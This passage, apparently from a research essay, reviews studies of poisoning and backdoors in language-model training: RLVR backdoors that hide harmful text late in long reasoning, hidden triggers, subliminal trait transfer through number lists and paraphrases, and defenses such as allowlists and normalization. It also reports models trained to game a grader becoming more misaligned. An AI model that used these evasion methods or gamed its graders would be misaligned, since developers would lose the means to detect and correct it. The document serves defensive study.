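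The attack also worked on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it succeeded 84.2% of the time after training on mathematics. It succeeded slightly more often when the reasoning was long, at 87.0% above 1,500 tokens and 83.0% below 500. Guo and colleagues report that the model placed the harmful content near the end of long reasoning, where a check of the opening would miss it.

They also compared this backdoor with one planted by supervised fine-tuning, using a 3-billion-parameter model and 200 poisoned examples for each. The table gives attack success rates, including those under CleanGen and CROW, two backdoor defenses.

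| Training method | Harmful requests like those in training | Other harmful tasks | With CleanGen | With CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.8% | 38.9% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| RLVR | 68.9% | 81.9% | 57.0% | 61.0% |

The RLVR backdoor spread much further to other kinds of harmful tasks and was harder to remove, so a developer can't assume that a defense tested on supervised poisoning will work as well in reinforcement learning.

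Guo and colleagues did not test any of the four narrowing defenses, but the attack's design suggests how the defenses would perform. A boxed answer and an answer normalizer affect only the part of the output that is already correct. In programming tasks, the attack needs no unusual package, so an allowlist wouldn't interfere with it. A smallest-change rule doesn't apply when the model writes a new program. A format that allowed only the answer would leave no room for the harmful text, but it would also remove the visible reasoning. In Fan's experiments, GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy when that reasoning was removed.

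Restricting the prompts might work better. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs long instructions, which make it easier to detect. A developer could extract only the problem from each purchased prompt and put it into a standard template. This would remove any instructions the attacker had placed outside the problem. No one seems to have tested this against their attack. An attacker could still try to hide instructions in the problem itself, since a word problem can contain almost any text.

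### Poison that waits for an unseen input

Tests that don't include a backdoor's trigger will miss the backdoor, which is the same weakness that the secret string in encryption exploits. Clarke and colleagues planted a backdoor through training data in a strict format. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only lists of integers in the requested format, so the training answers contained no German words. They then fine-tuned the original model on these lists.

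A model trained on 5,000 of the poisoned lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists that the same model had written for other users, without the German instruction, it gave German answers to 72.0% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael. It still answered in English when the questions mentioned other names or none. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

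Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Let *a* be the weight that the model gives to the number task as a cue for German, and *b* the weight it gives to the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both cues, so training requires only that

*a* + *b* = 1

Many values satisfy this equation, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. The clean lists contain the task but show no sign of the German instruction, so they push *a* toward 0 and *b* toward 1. Ordinary questions that mention Michael don't contain the number task, so only *b* affects the answer.

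This makes it risky to test each supplier's data separately. A developer might train a small model on one set of environments, find nothing wrong and then mix them with clean data that activates the backdoor. Clean data isn't always necessary, however. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the habit from 100,000 poisoned lists alone, answering in German 74.0% of the time in one run.

The effect also occurred with a more harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which an assistant gamed the stated evaluation criterion, all under a system prompt that told it to aim only at passing the grader. When they replaced most of these examples with clean ones under a normal prompt, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the grader prompt and didn't change under the normal prompt.

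The number lists also show that a strict format can leave a lot of choice. Ten integers from 0 to 999 can carry up to about 100 bits. If the task had been to keep adding 3 to the last number, only one list of a given length would have been correct. The poisoned and clean examples would then have differed only in the names in their prompts, so the lists could not have carried the German habit. A task with only one correct answer is the closest counterpart to unique ciphertexts, although a wrong reference answer could still plant a backdoor.

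Developers can reduce the damage from an unknown trigger by continuing to enforce the constraints after training. For example, an allowlist enforced at installation blocks an unlisted package even if no one knows what made the model request it. This works for agents with narrow jobs, but a general assistant also gives advice and writes letters, which have no canonical form to enforce.

### Poison spread across word choice

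The German number lists are an example of subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that doesn't mention the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) trained a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls. The student chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

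Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through wording alone. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

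The new student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often than a student trained on paraphrases by a neutral teacher. The effects for elephants and wolves were only two or three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

The preference also passed to the student when the sentences contradicted it. When the teacher loved dolphins but paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and the rise for eagles was 12.8 points. The researchers found slightly softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases, probably too few to explain these increases. They tested only animal preferences and one model, and no human readers checked the paraphrases systematically.

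In this experiment, the paraphrasing introduced the trait. A developer who uses a language model as a normalizer and then fine-tunes a model on the rewritten outputs could therefore pass on the normalizer's own preferences.

### Paraphrasing every sample

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to ordinary instructions and answers. They told a teacher model to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. They collected its answers to about 52,000 general-purpose prompts, then removed any that matched one of about 100 patterns associated with the target or that a language model judged favorable to the target. Most of the remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies.

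Unlike most examples of subliminal learning, this one worked across model families. For example, answers written by Gemma 3 changed GPT-4.1's preferences. In another filtering test, a language model that was told the target and the method removed only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer before training. In one case, it changed "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." to "Bags of ice. Trash bags. Extension cords.", removing the British expression "bin liners". For comparison, the researchers trained other students on the original answers with a random 10% removed. The table shows how often each student named the exact target when asked for a favorite.

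| Target | GPT-4.1, original answers | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, original answers | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Students trained on clean data almost never named these targets. Paraphrasing cut the average rate from 58% to 36%, and cut the Reagan rate for GPT-4.1 mini by more than two-thirds, so Draganov and colleagues understate the reductions when they call them marginal. Paraphrasing still left enough of the signal to change the models' preferences, and it didn't lower the United Kingdom rate for GPT-4.1 mini.

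Conditional poisons can also survive paraphrasing. In one version, a backdoor made models favor Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a language-model judge flagged every model that had an unconditional preference for Reagan, but also 30% of clean controls. The same questions were much less effective at exposing the backdoor.

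*Phantom Transfer* also offers some of the best evidence for narrowing. Draganov and colleagues sorted the prompts by how many different reasonable answers each one allowed. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended prompts named the target, Catholicism, more than 50% of the time. With 5,000 answers to prompts in the middle of the range, the rate stayed below 20%. The researchers suspect that a request for a story gives the teacher more ways to express the preference than a question about arithmetic does.

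Tasks with few reasonable answers were not completely safe, since adding poisoned answers to the least open-ended prompts strengthened the effect more than adding clean answers did. The comparison used only one target and one student model, and answers to open-ended prompts may have been longer. Still, the comparison supports buying only tasks with narrow answers from outside suppliers.

The poisoned share of the data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked about as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this poison. But it strengthened the backdoor in the German number lists, and it would do little against Guo and colleagues' attack, which depended on the number of poisoned prompts.

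### The steering-vector explanation

As a model reads text, it computes internal numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to the activations to change the model's behavior. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that a student model trained on the teacher model's outputs learns a similar vector.

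They estimated the teacher's vector by comparing activations with and without the instruction:

*v* = average over prompts *x* of [*h*(trait instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*)]

Here *h* is the model's activations. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote number sequences, the student learned almost none of the preference, although the teacher still had its instruction. When they added the vector without the instruction, the student learned the preference. They also measured the direction in which training had shifted the student's activations. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the learned behavior.

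This explains why some preferences transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, preferences generally transferred best when adding the vector directly had the strongest effect. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect and the preference didn't transfer. It also explains why subliminal learning rarely crosses model families. A vector's side effects on apparently meaningless choices, such as which number comes next, differ from one model to another.

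A developer could therefore look for poison in the model's activations instead of the text. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing activations before and after training, which could reveal a shift that no reader would notice in the data. But legitimate training changes the activations too, so the developer would still have to determine which shifts are harmful.

The training method also matters. Blank and colleagues found the effect when they trained a small set of added weights (low-rank training), but not when they trained all the weights of three models. The effect also depended on using an optimizer that scales each weight's update separately, such as the widely used Adam. They could not fully explain this, and a clean result in one setting does not guarantee a clean result in another.

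Steering vectors may not explain *Phantom Transfer*. When Draganov and colleagues used them in place of the teacher's instruction, students named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time in most settings, even though the unfiltered training answers openly praised the target. The researchers suggest instead that different models learn many of the same associations between wording and subject during pretraining. If so, a developer can't make outside text safe just by training a different family of model on it.

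Another option is to find and remove the parts of the text that carry the trait. In number sequences, the trait is carried mostly by "divergence tokens", the points where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, report that these make up about 10% of the data. To find them, a developer needs to compare teachers with different preferences, and a developer who bought the data is unlikely to have those teachers.

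Weckbecker and colleagues tested methods that estimate each token's influence without those extra teachers. For a preference for dogs in one small model, the 10% of tokens with the highest scores had as much effect as the whole dataset. For a preference for elephants in the same model, the scores separated influential tokens from harmless ones less clearly. A normalizer could therefore rewrite most of a text and still miss the few influential tokens.

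### From imitation to reinforcement

All of these transfer studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which a student learns to reproduce text that another model wrote. In RLVR, the policy learns from its own outputs. The attacker can influence what the policy reads and which outputs earn a reward, but doesn't supply text for it to reproduce token by token. A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per output, far less than a paragraph of the attacker's chosen words could convey.

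Hidden influence may survive even when each label carries only one bit. Weckbecker and colleagues cite work in which it passed through binary preference labels, which record only which of two answers is better. A biased model acting as judge might therefore pass on a trait through its verdicts, but Draganov and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

A developer could also introduce a trait before reinforcement learning begins by fine-tuning the starting model on outside text. Constraints during RLVR might then leave the trait in place, just as they might leave a preference for one code style.

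### The four defenses compared

No published study appears to have tested any of the four defenses in reinforcement learning against an attacker who knows how they work. The table therefore combines evidence from other settings with inferences from each defense's design.

| Kind of poison | Required answer format | Smallest-change rule | Dependency allowlist | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
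| Wrong reference answer or test | Accepts a wrong answer in the right format | Favors a shorter version of whatever the test requires | Blocks unlisted packages, but not a listed one that an attacker has taken over | Preserves the wrong content |
| Text outside the checked part | Blocks it only if the format covers the whole output | Discourages extra code, but not text the metric ignores | No effect unless the poison uses an unlisted package | No effect if the text is merely copied alongside correct answers |
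| Behavior that waits for a trigger | Limits the behavior only where the developer still enforces the format | May discourage additions during training, but not on unseen inputs | Blocks unlisted packages if the developer still enforces the list | Cleans delivered outputs only if the developer still uses it, and only the choices it covers |
| Trait spread across word choice | Leaves little room in a short canonical answer, but plenty in free text | Limits needless code changes, but not wording in ignored comments | No effect | Can weaken the trait, but paraphrasing often leaves much of it |

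Normalization can work well when it covers the choice that carries the trigger. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, standardizing the type of code style used as the trigger nearly eliminated the backdoor, but the attacker did not choose a new trigger after seeing the rule.

Existing tests of informed opponents don't cover an attacker who adapts poisoned environments to these constraints. Draganov and colleagues gave the defender full knowledge of the attack, but did not have the attacker adapt to each defense. Horlboge and colleagues tested opponents that adapted to normalization, but these were authorship classifiers. In a comparable RLVR test, the attacker would see the format rules, edit penalty, allowlist and formatter settings, then design new environments around the choices these left open.
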